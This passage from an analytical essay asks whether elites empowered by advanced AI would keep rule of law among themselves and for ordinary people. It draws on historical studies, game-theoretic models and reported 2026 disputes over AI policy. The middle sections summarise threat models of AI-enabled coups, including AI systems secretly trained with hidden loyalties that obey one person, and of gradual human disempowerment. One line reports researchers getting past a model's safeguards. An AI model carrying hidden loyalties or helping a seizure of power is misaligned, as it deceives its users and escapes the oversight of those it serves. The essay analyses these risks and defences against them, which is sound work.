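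Better data exist on the related question of whether countries should build a strong state before they democratise. The Loop's *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development* describes a study of data from 1789 to 2019, which found that democratising first did not harm growth. But the study measured state capacity and growth, not rights or law among elites.

The rule of law among elites probably makes its extension to ordinary people easier without causing it. Once courts exist, letting more people use them takes few additional resources, and South Africa's negotiators could trust a written guarantee partly because courts had enforced such guarantees before. But courts can also protect exclusion. American judges enforced slaveholders' property rights for decades, and later upheld Mississippi's voting tests.

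### Unrest and the vote

Most cross-country research is about voting rights, because historians can date a change in voting rules more easily than a change in how judges treat the poor. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used worldwide data on voting rules since the first representative institutions. He concluded that poorer men mostly won the vote by fighting for it, while parties gave women the vote when the parties expected to gain from it.

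A later paper, Przeworski's *Suffrage and Voting Secrecy in General Elections* (2010), reports that the number of strikes, demonstrations and riots in a year was the most important predictor of extensions of the vote to the lower classes. It also predicted the change from public to secret voting. Governments or their chosen successors won 92 per cent of the elections they contested under public voting and 76 per cent under secret voting. An elite could therefore extend the vote and keep most of its power for a time by keeping voting public, so that landlords and employers could see how people voted.

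People may riot because a government is already weakening, so riots that come before a reform may not have caused it. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoided this problem by looking at revolutions in other countries. News of a revolution abroad can encourage people at home and frighten their rulers, even if nothing at home has changed. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark promised to let more people vote as revolution spread through central Europe.

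Aidt and Jensen studied European countries between 1820 and 1938. In 12 western ones, an additional revolution abroad went with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. The effect built up to about 30 points in the long run. In a separate analysis of when countries passed reforms, one more revolution raised the odds of reform by 75 per cent. A country with a 4 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year would then have a chance of nearly 7 per cent.

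The main alternative explanation is that liberal ideas caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To check this, Aidt and Jensen counted how many of some 370 prominent liberals, including writers, scholars and politicians, lived in each country or in exile from it each year. These numbers had no significant effect on reform, and the effect of revolutions remained. The test is useful but crude, since a country's liberal mood depends on far more than its prominent liberals. The estimated effect of revolutions became less precise when Aidt and Jensen controlled for everything that affected all countries in the same year, because news of a revolution reaches every country at about the same time.

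Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes a further test, which used droughts to predict riots. Riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. But droughts also make governments poorer, which may weaken them even without riots.

Revolt looks more effective in the statistics than in the cases. Sparta's helots, the followers of Spartacus and the English rebels of 1381 all failed to win lasting rights by revolt. The studies test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which allows for some failures. In Aidt and Jensen's version, the elite represses revolt if it can easily use force or would lose a lot under democracy. Both were true of Sparta. The statistics also mostly cover states that already had elections or were about to have them, where rulers were probably less willing to kill their opponents on the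 scale seen in these three cases.

### Soldiers and railways

Ancient Rome and the American Civil War suggest that states give rights to the men they need as soldiers. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested this on 1,371 country-years (one country observed for one year), which included 47 extensions of the male franchise. They estimated that a country at war with a conscript army had an 11.9 per cent chance of extending the franchise in a given year. The chance was 2.3 per cent with conscription in peacetime and about 1.5 per cent without conscription, in war or peace.

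Conscription did not make women's suffrage or other democratic reforms more likely. Ingesson and colleagues therefore think that governments were compensating soldiers with the vote, since fear of armed men returning home should have led to wider reforms. But Przeworski found that the size of the army never mattered, and that wartime was no different from other periods. The two results may be compatible, because he did not look separately at conscript armies. However, there were only 47 extensions to study, so the estimate for conscript armies at war must rest on few cases, and I would not put much weight on its exact size.

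The need for so many soldiers was fairly recent. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. In wartime the average great power had about 1.7 per cent of its population under arms in the nineteenth century and 3.4 per cent in the twentieth. The paper finds a jump after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, but none after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it crossed, so a force of millions would have starved.

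Conscription that the rich could not easily escape mostly came after the railway, in Austria in 1868 and in Russia in 1874. Armies then shrank after 1970, as missiles let states strike precisely from a distance. The evidence that railways increased mobilisation is good, since countries with longer networks mobilised more people and governments seldom built extra track because they expected a war. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because Onorato and colleagues could not rule out that the countries that bought missiles already wanted smaller armies.

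Great powers needed millions of soldiers for roughly a century, and most European men gained the vote during that time. Industry, cities and trade unions were also growing, so the overlap alone cannot show how many of those men gained the vote because states needed soldiers.

### What famous cases leave out

North, Wallis and Weingast built their account of the transition on Britain, France and the United States, where it succeeded. Studying only successes makes their common features look like causes. All three had durable corporations, but so did Venice. Including failures such as Venice and Poland-Lithuania partly corrects for this, but historians have also paid most attention to elites that left good records and to revolts large and alarming enough for someone to record.

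Extensions of the vote were rare. Ingesson and colleagues count 47, which means that countries still excluding some men extended the vote in only about 3 per cent of years. Even these data leave out most of the people who had no rights. Przeworski excluded the United States because its states set their own voting rules, and colonies usually appear only after independence. None of these studies measures whether a poor man could win in court against a rich one, so historical cases remain the best evidence on that question.

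All eleven elites needed ordinary people to some extent, so comparing them cannot show directly what an elite that did not need ordinary people would do.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

The threat of revolt is the best-supported explanation, because studies using three different research designs found evidence for it and some rulers, such as Alexander II, said they feared revolt. Its effect on equality in court is less certain than its effect on voting rights.

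Military service ranks second to revolt as an explanation for the extension of rights. Rome's plebeians and Black American soldiers gained rights when the state badly needed them to fight, and Ingesson and colleagues' results fit this pattern. It ranks below revolt because those results disagree with Przeworski's, and because Athens did not reward the slaves and foreigners who had helped to restore its democracy.

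Competition within the elite ranks a close third, and might rank higher if it could be measured well across countries. It explains Disraeli's reform of 1867 better than fear does. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) finds that 44 per cent of the countries that gave women the vote did so gradually, after some men already had it. She argues that politicians in these countries who faced competition supported reform if they expected women to vote for their party. But in Louisiana, a close election led the Democrats to take the vote away from Black men.

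The fourth cause is conquest. An invading army freed the Messenian helots, and federal troops imposed Black men's right to vote on the American South. Conquerors or colonial powers also imposed women's suffrage in 28 per cent of the countries Teele studied. The causes are unusually clear in these cases, but they are weak evidence of what an elite will do if nobody invades.

The evidence that elites extend legal protection because they need labour is weaker than the idea's prominence in economic models would suggest. Labour shortages helped English villeins, but Victorian employers prosecuted more workers when they needed them most. Strikes helped to change South Africa partly because the army could not end the wider revolt, so that case supports revolt as an explanation as much as it supports the need for labour.

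Conviction comes last, mostly because it is hard to measure. Przeworski counts 94 countries whose first electoral rules gave the vote to all men or all adults, with secret ballots. All but three adopted those rules after the First World War. By then, leaders of new states seem to have regarded a wide franchise as normal, though they may have been copying others or seeking foreign approval.

Military service and labour can lead to the extension of the rule of law only while the elite needs ordinary people. Revolt can do so even when the elite does not need them, but only if the elite cannot easily suppress them. Historically, suppression usually required soldiers, many drawn from the same population. Rivals within an elite also need ordinary people, if only for their votes or willingness to fight. Only conquest and conviction can extend the rule of law to people who have nothing to offer the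 elite and cannot threaten it.

Rights can also give people new leverage. Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas (2024), in *Peasants into Citizens*, compared French places where the rules let different shares of men vote in local elections under the monarchy of 1830 to 1848. They argue that having the vote drew ordinary people into politics and made them better able to organise. If so, a group that gained the vote because an elite needed its work may be able to defend its rights after that need has gone, as unemployed South Africans have done so far.

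## Whether AI-empowered elites would keep impersonal rules among themselves

The elites in all eleven societies depended on their own members as well as on ordinary people. Kings needed barons who would fight, and Venetian investors needed merchants who would sail. If a powerful man broke a rule at another's expense, his victim might retaliate, the others might join forces against him, and he would have to deal with the same people the next year. An AI-empowered elite consists of the people who control advanced AI systems and can use them in place of human workers, officials and soldiers. Its members might constrain one another in the same ways, or one of them might no longer face these constraints.

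### Why a leader lets his captains depose him

The economist Roger Myerson modelled the bond between a ruler and the people who fight for him. The ruler collects revenue R each year from an island. Challengers arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and he loses power if he loses a battle. If he has n captains and the challenger has m, he wins with probability

p = nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ)

where s measures how much a larger force counts. Each battle costs a captain c. The ruler pays his captains in peacetime, so they fight only if they expect him to keep his promise. If r is the yearly rate at which everyone discounts the future, the lowest yearly pay for which a captain will fight is

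y = c(r + λ) / p

In Myerson's example, revenue is 90, c is 5, r is 5 per cent, s is 1.5 and λ is 0.2, or one challenge every five years on average. Leaders competing for power each recruit 30 captains, so each wins half of his battles. Each captain is paid 5 × (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 2.5. Together the captains receive 75 of the 90, and the ruler keeps 15.

The value of holding power is what the ruler keeps each year, divided by the discount rate plus his yearly risk of defeat:

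(R − ny) / (r + λ(1 − p))

If the ruler keeps paying his captains, his position is worth 15 / 0.15 = 100 to him. If he stops paying once he has won, he keeps all 90 until the next challenger beats him, which is worth 90 / 0.25 = 360. He would rather cheat, and captains who foresee this won't fight for him. Threatening to stay home next time wouldn't deter him, because the 360 already accounts for their absence.

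A leader's followers will fight for him if they can remove him as soon as he cheats any one of them, since cheating then gains him nothing. To do this, they have to meet regularly and notice when he mistreats a colleague. Myerson calls such a gathering a court, in the royal sense. A leader who wants followers therefore gains by giving them the power to depose him.

Myerson thinks English common law began this way, when Henry II had to assure the former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally. Stalin is a difficult case for this account because he terrorised his own courtiers and stayed in power. Myerson answers that a tyrant can keep his courtiers too suspicious of one another to act together, but that Stalin's early supporters must have misjudged him.

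### Machines in place of captains

Myerson's model has no machines in it, but his formula still works if a ruler can use machines that fight without expecting a reward.

| Who fights for the ruler | Chance of winning a battle | Yearly pay to supporters | Value of holding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 captains who can depose him | 1/2 | 75 | 100 |
| Nobody, after he cheats captains who cannot depose him | 0 | 0 | 360 |
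| Unpaid machines as strong as a rival's 30 captains | 1/2 | 0 | 600 |
| Unpaid machines that always win | 1 | 0 | 1,800 |

A ruler with such machines has no reason to let anyone depose him. The machines don't have to be good. Before his first battle, a leader with 30 captains has a one-in-two chance of something worth 100, so his expected payoff is 50. Machines that won only one battle in eight would give him a one-in-eight chance of something worth 400, which is also an expected payoff of 50.

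Real machines cost money to run. If they cost 75 a year and fought as well as the captains, the ruler would be no better off with them, but he would prefer them if they cost less. People also have to build and repair the machines and make their chips. Engineers who could switch the machines off would be in the captains' position, so he would have to keep his promises to them. But they would be a much smaller group than an army's officers, and he would need them less as AI systems learned to do their work.

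### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to modern states. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, the commander of the special forces did not carry out an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament, according to his later testimony. The lawmakers voted the decree down that night.

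Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI systems better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks could help a few people take power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him while they appeared to serve their users, which would give him agents in every army and ministry that bought them. Or a company's leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use thousands of copies to plan and hack. Because AI systems can help to build their successors, a small lead could also become a large one. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are therefore best placed to attempt a coup, which Davidson and colleagues think could happen even in an established democracy.

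This argument is about what future AI systems would make possible, and nobody has yet staged such a coup. It depends on governments giving AI systems control of weapons and offices before those governments can check whom the systems obey. Officers and officials have good reason to object, because they would lose both their jobs and their power to refuse orders. Factions in a natural state refuse to disarm for much the same reason. But a government that fears falling behind a foreign rival may overrule its officers and officials, and it could replace them gradually, justifying each step on ordinary grounds.

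Davidson and colleagues also propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy from several suppliers. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so they would all refuse together, which soldiers seldom do, or all act on a hidden loyalty together.

### Courts, companies and command

North, Wallis and Weingast's first doorstep condition, rule of law for elites, relies on officials as well as judges. Dragu and Polborn (2021) model a ruler who would prefer to break the law. His officials know that a later government may punish them for carrying out illegal orders, so they carry out such orders slowly. Suppose an illegal policy would be worth 10 to the ruler if fully carried out, and the best lawful policy is worth 6. If his officials do half the work, the illegal policy is worth only 5, and he keeps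 to the law. AI officials that did not fear later punishment would do all of the work, and he would break the law.

Human officials can also fail to restrain a ruler. Dragu and Polborn point out that officials face a coordination problem, since each one's best choice depends on what the others do. With AI officials, the outcome depends on who decides how to train them. If the ruler decides, there may be nobody to slow him down even when a court rules against him.

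AI could strengthen the second condition, that organisations outlive their members. A state could run AI systems that keep carrying out its contracts whoever is in office. Control of the systems would have to belong to the office, so that it passes to each new holder. If the systems obeyed one person instead, he could turn them against the state, as Sulla did when he led his soldiers to Rome against its elected government.

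The third condition, political control of the military, seems the most vulnerable. Unarmed people can control an army partly because officers may refuse an unauthorised order and soldiers won't serve unpaid. An automated force, once built, needs no wages and may act on one person's order. A parliament could require several people in different branches of government to authorise any use of the weapons, and have that requirement built into them, but it would have to do so before the force existed.

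### One leader or several

Whether powerful people attack one another depends on how evenly matched they are. Suppose two rivals each earn 1 a year in peace, and a war would destroy a quarter of the total and leave the winner with the remaining 1.5. A side gains on average from attacking only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. Under Myerson's formula with s = 1.5, that requires about 1.6 times the rival's force. A side with a tenth more force than its rival has only a 54 per cent chance of winning, while one with twice the force has a 74 per cent chance and one with ten times the force has a 97 per cent chance.

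The stronger side may prefer to demand a larger share without fighting, and the weaker side will often agree. This keeps the peace, but under rules that favour one party by name. Elites are more likely to share impersonal rules when they are nearly equal in power and expect to remain so. A side that expects to fall far behind has a reason to attack while it still can.

In July 2026 the gaps between the leading developers looked fairly small. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model that largely caught up with Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It beat them on at least one independent test, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. CNBC described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as quickly closing the gap. Such widely available models make it harder for a few people to have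 capabilities nobody else has.

None of the American companies seems to have been irreplaceable. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Comparisons of released models can hide a larger gap. Anthropic at first gave its strongest model, Mythos, only to a handful of partners, so a company's staff may have much better models than outsiders can test. Scores also measure how capable one copy of a model is. An army or a research programme would run a great many copies, which takes chips, so two countries with equally good models could be very unequal in a conflict. The United States is trying to keep its advantage over China in chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule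 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

### Why rivals might still keep to rules

A state that is behind in AI can still be dangerous. Several countries have nuclear missiles, and a leader in AI would need to be very sure of disabling all of them before it could ignore those countries. Rivals may also remain useful to each other, because no country or company makes everything that advanced AI needs. These are strong reasons to expect states to bargain with each other. Individual members of an elite, such as company founders, have less protection because they don't control nuclear weapons.

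AI may also make agreements easier to check. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites for 13 years. The inspections ended in 2001, and by 2014 the United States was accusing Russia of breaking the treaty. States are reluctant to let foreign inspectors into a data centre because the inspectors could copy what they saw. Two states could instead agree on an AI inspector that examined everything, reported only whether each side had kept the agreement, and then erased its memory. But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector, which is again the problem of hidden loyalties.

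The owners of AI companies also depend on courts to protect their wealth. Most of it is in shares, which are worth little if a ruler can take them. This gives the owners a reason to defend one another's legal rights, as English landholders did. The reason weakens if one of them can get what he wants directly from his own machines and no longer needs investors. The Riyadh detentions suggest that someone with an independent income can bear the consequences of frightening investors.

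### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and an AI company fought over who could set limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

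Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes, and the results conflicted. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing first. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after it had already taken two of the three measures at issue. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. Officials kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the ban and were still discussing work with Mythos.

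In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation under the other statute. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that two judges thought Hegseth had stayed within his authority, because he was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. The third judge dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still open in November.

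Legal opinion is divided. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from buying Anthropic's products for their civilian work.

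Threats decided the outcome in February, but the law has mattered since. Nobody arrested Anthropic's managers, and they could challenge the president in court and win at least once. The case resembles Weingast's game, in which a ruler abuses one group and counts on the other to accept a share of the gains. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Yet employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did four technology trade associations, 149 former judges, and a group of retired senior officers. This was the kind of joint resistance that makes rules hold among elites, although it did not persuade the appeals court.

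### Who may use the newest models

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register 2026), set up a voluntary review of new models. Companies could let the government test a model for up to 30 days before they released it to "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing, and notes that officials would set the threshold for review through a classified process. Companies therefore could not read the full rule that applied to them, much as Roman plebeians could not read the patricians' legal procedures.

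Bargaining shaped even this order. The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). That draft had allowed up to 90 days of testing, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those inside the United States, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic, as summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The security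 concern may well have been real, but the government addressed its order to one company and lifted the restrictions on 30 June after weeks of negotiation.

OpenAI avoided such an order by agreeing to let the government screen the users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). In July, sources told CNBC that the White House would now decide which companies got early access to new models. A White House official denied this, saying such decisions rested "entirely with the companies". The sources were anonymous, but the events of June support their account better than the denial.

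Early access is valuable because it lets a company find and fix weaknesses in its software before attackers can use the same model. It is therefore the kind of privilege that holds a natural state together, and nobody had published general conditions for getting it. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described companies that were eager to join the trusted partners but unsure how. In Wallis's terms, this was government by identity rules. It may be temporary, since officials were improvising under time pressure, and American states also granted corporate charters one at a time before they wrote general laws.

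### Rules between states

The chip rule of November 2026 was much closer to an impersonal rule for American exporters. It defined the equipment, customers and countries it covered in general terms and named no favoured seller. It was stricter than its predecessor for buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempted many American-owned firms there. The United States could impose it without foreign governments' agreement because other countries wanted its chips, so the rule reflects an unequal relationship as much as a lawful one.

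In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, leaders of nearly equal powers, affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement provided for no inspections, and neither government could see inside the other's command system, so each had to rely on the other's fear that a machine would start a war by mistake.

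## Whether the majority would keep its legal protection once it is no longer needed

Powerful people may keep their agreements with one another and still leave everyone else unprotected. In most of the historical cases, outsiders gained legal rights when the elite needed their work or military service, or feared their revolt. Several recent writers argue that advanced AI could take away this leverage. The majority, meaning everyone outside the AI-empowered elite, would then keep its rights only as long as that elite wished.

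### How AI could remove the leverage

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because strikes and riots endangered their factories and their lives. If AI systems and robots did the work, strikes would no longer stop production, and riots would be easier to prevent. He cites research which found that Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases help quell it. He presents this scenario as a worst case, not a forecast.

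Carvalho thinks such an elite could be more dangerous than feudal lords. A lord could not grow his own food, so he lived among stewards, clerks and blacksmiths to whom he owed customary duties. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to build household robots, which cook, clean and farm the family's land. The family stops selling cars and paying wages, so the state loses the taxes on both. The family also has less reason to care how other people are doing.

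*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans it. People influence a government openly by voting, but they also influence it because it cannot run without them. Most governments depend on their citizens' taxes, and police and soldiers can refuse an order. Each time an official replaces people with cheaper and better AI systems, people lose a little of this influence. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted legislation, it might become so complex that citizens who still had the right to sue could not understand the rules without an AI adviser.

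Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps with less crime and better public services, but have little say. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Legal protection could survive relative disempowerment for a long time, but people would have no way to defend it if the government decided to withdraw it.

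Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies that earn their income from AI will lose their reasons to invest in people. They expect the effect to be stronger than in oil states, because oil runs out and people have to extract it. They suggest that one warning sign would be taxes on AI companies growing to a share of government revenue similar to oil's in those states. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

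The Gulf monarchies are partial evidence for this, since their citizens receive generous benefits but have few rights they can enforce. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year, and had each lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences mainly to threats of revolt, which had pushed most Gulf rulers, especially Oman's, to build welfare states.

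This suggests that a ruler's fear of people can protect them even when the ruler does not need their work or taxes. Drago and Laine doubt this would hold for a state with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every threat early and put down an uprising with cheap drones. That seems right for a government that has automated its police and army, but one that still relied on human officers would have more to fear.

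### What the model of equal law predicts

The model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky gives a more exact prediction. In the worked example used earlier, elite members gain from working harder as long as

0.25f′(y) + 0.3f′(x) > 1

where f′(y) and f′(x) are the extra benefits from one more unit of elite and ordinary effort. If both are 2, the left side is 1.1, and an elite that can impose only mild punishment chooses equal law. Suppose that machines now do much of the work, so that another unit of human effort yields only 1.5 after the first. The left side falls to 0.825. An exempt elite member gets about 4.5, compared with 3.5 under equal law, and the elite keeps its immunity.

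AI would probably also make punishment more effective and make the country richer without much human work. In the model, both changes make equal law less likely, as does a loss of political influence among ordinary people.

The model is less informative about the extreme case in which ordinary effort adds nothing. The second term would then vanish, and elite members would accept punishment only if their own effort was extremely productive. But such an elite would gain nothing from forcing people to work, so it would have less reason to oppress them as Spartans and planters did. It might instead neglect them or take their land. The model cannot show whether it would, because it assumes everyone shares in whatever anyone produces and leaves out property the elite could seize.

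### Would wronging the majority damage trust among the elite?

A man who robs the weak might also rob the strong, so members of an elite could have a reason to avoid partners who mistreat ordinary people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject a version of this argument for advanced AIs in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that two AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them and ignore everyone else's claims, including those of humans, just as a farmer can take eggs from his own hens without getting a reputation as a thief. The AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, and then neither would need to judge the other's honesty by how it treats humans.

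Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AIs, but the hen example applies to any group that can tell its members from outsiders, and history mostly supports it. Planters in the American South hired out slaves to one another under contracts that the courts enforced, and cruelty to a slave did not make a man a riskier borrower. Polish nobles defended one another's liberties while their serfs had no court to turn to. In Sparta, a citizen was more likely to lose his neighbours' trust by being lenient to helots than by being cruel to them.

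Members of an elite can lose their place or privileges, as poorer Spartans and Roman town councillors did, so those near its edge have some reason to want protection for people just outside it. The Athenian law against assaulting slaves may be an example, since attackers could mistake poor citizens for slaves.

That reason weakens if a camera can identify everyone. Fear of losing elite status can also lead people to define more exactly who belongs to the elite, as in Venice, where the poorer nobles demanded exact rules about who was noble. So elite members' distrust of one another is unlikely to protect the majority by itself. Reputation did help Black South Africans, but only because bankers and voters abroad cared how the government treated them.

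### Cheap protection and shared property

An elite might go on protecting people simply because it would cost little. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a tenth of its output could give everyone today's average income. Courts would also cost less if AI systems did most of the legal work. Qatar's rulers seem to be generous partly because they have few citizens and a lot of gas, so generosity costs them little.

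Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that spent the money on more computing power. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, making food and housing expensive even as other goods became cheap. This matters for legal protection because an elite gives up far more by respecting some rights than others. Protecting people from assault deprives the elite of nothing it wants, but a smallholder's title to land might block a data centre or a power station.

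Small owners may be safer than this suggests if they and the elite rely on the same law. A pension fund's shares and a founder's shares are the same kind of property, so seizing the fund's shares would set a precedent for seizing the founder's, just as seizing one English landholder's inheritance set a precedent for seizing another's.

The English enclosures show the limits of such protection. Between about 1750 and 1850 Parliament passed some 4,000 acts that divided up common fields and pastures, usually at the request of people who owned most of the land by value. Small owners with a legal title received plots in exchange, though many had trouble paying for the fences. Families who had grazed a cow on the common by custom but had no title often received nothing. Property law would do just as little for people who live on wages and own little property. The poorer half of American households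 own only about 1 per cent of all shares.

### Votes and convictions

Voters in democracies still have power and could use it to secure their position before AI weakens them. Norway is a hopeful example. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy with honest officials since 1905, and its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the intelligence curse. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

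Norway is good evidence that voters can control a windfall, but weaker evidence that they could keep their power after losing their economic importance, because most of the government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil and Norwegians still do the country's work. Unemployed South Africans have kept their votes and their grants for three decades, which is more encouraging. But Louisiana's Black voters lost the right to vote in 1898, although the US constitution still guaranteed it, because nobody with the force to defend it was willing to do so.

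Some elites may also protect people because they think it right. Britain's abolition of slavery is the best historical case. The slaves in its Caribbean colonies had no vote, yet in 1833 Parliament freed them and paid their owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending. A large revolt in Jamaica a year earlier had probably made slavery look more dangerous, and the freed people had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Even so, abolition was very expensive, and the people who campaigned for it had little to gain for themselves.

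Carvalho expects AI to weaken such convictions, because they depend on shared identity and everyday contact, and rich families with robots could withdraw from both. The British campaigners are evidence against his view, since most of them had probably never met a Caribbean slave. But their conviction had an effect partly because they had some power over Parliament, which they pressured through petitions and elections. When the powerful act on conviction alone, they also choose whom to protect. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, people protect some animals, such as pets, according to their own values and tastes.

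### Do the owners of machines need customers?

Company owners might pay people an income because they need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models this idea. It assumes that each good belongs to one "oligarch" and that people buy goods in order of need, starting with bread, until their money runs out. In the model, AI replaces all skilled workers, so everyone earns the wage for unskilled work.

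Suppose this wage is 10, and every good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Workers buy the ten most basic goods, so the maker of the twelfth sells nothing. A one-third tax on profits would pay for a transfer of 2 to each worker, who could then afford twelve goods. The maker of the twelfth would earn 0.33 per customer after tax and would support the transfer. A baker would oppose it, because his customers could already afford bread and his profit per customer would fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

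The outcome depends on who controls policy. If one maker of luxuries decides, he sets the tax just high enough for people to buy his product. If he cannot raise taxes that far, he may prefer to restrict the use of AI. But if the oligarchs compete to bribe politicians, the makers of necessities win and there is no transfer. In the example, the oligarchs' combined profits are 5 per worker without the tax and 4 with it.

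The argument is even weaker if unskilled work also loses its value. An owner who gives people the money to buy his goods gets back only his own money, and he has still paid to make the goods. He would do better to trade with other owners. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to do this, buying land, energy, chips and robots from one another. The need for customers could therefore support incomes for a while, but it is a poor basis for lasting rights.

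### How fast could this happen?

All of these arguments assume that AI will replace most human work, and some researchers think this will take longer than the technology alone would suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which grouped AI with technologies such as electricity and the internet.

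If they are right, voters and courts have more time to act. But people may not resist a gradual loss when each small step has a sensible reason. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of change, so a slow pace does not refute them.

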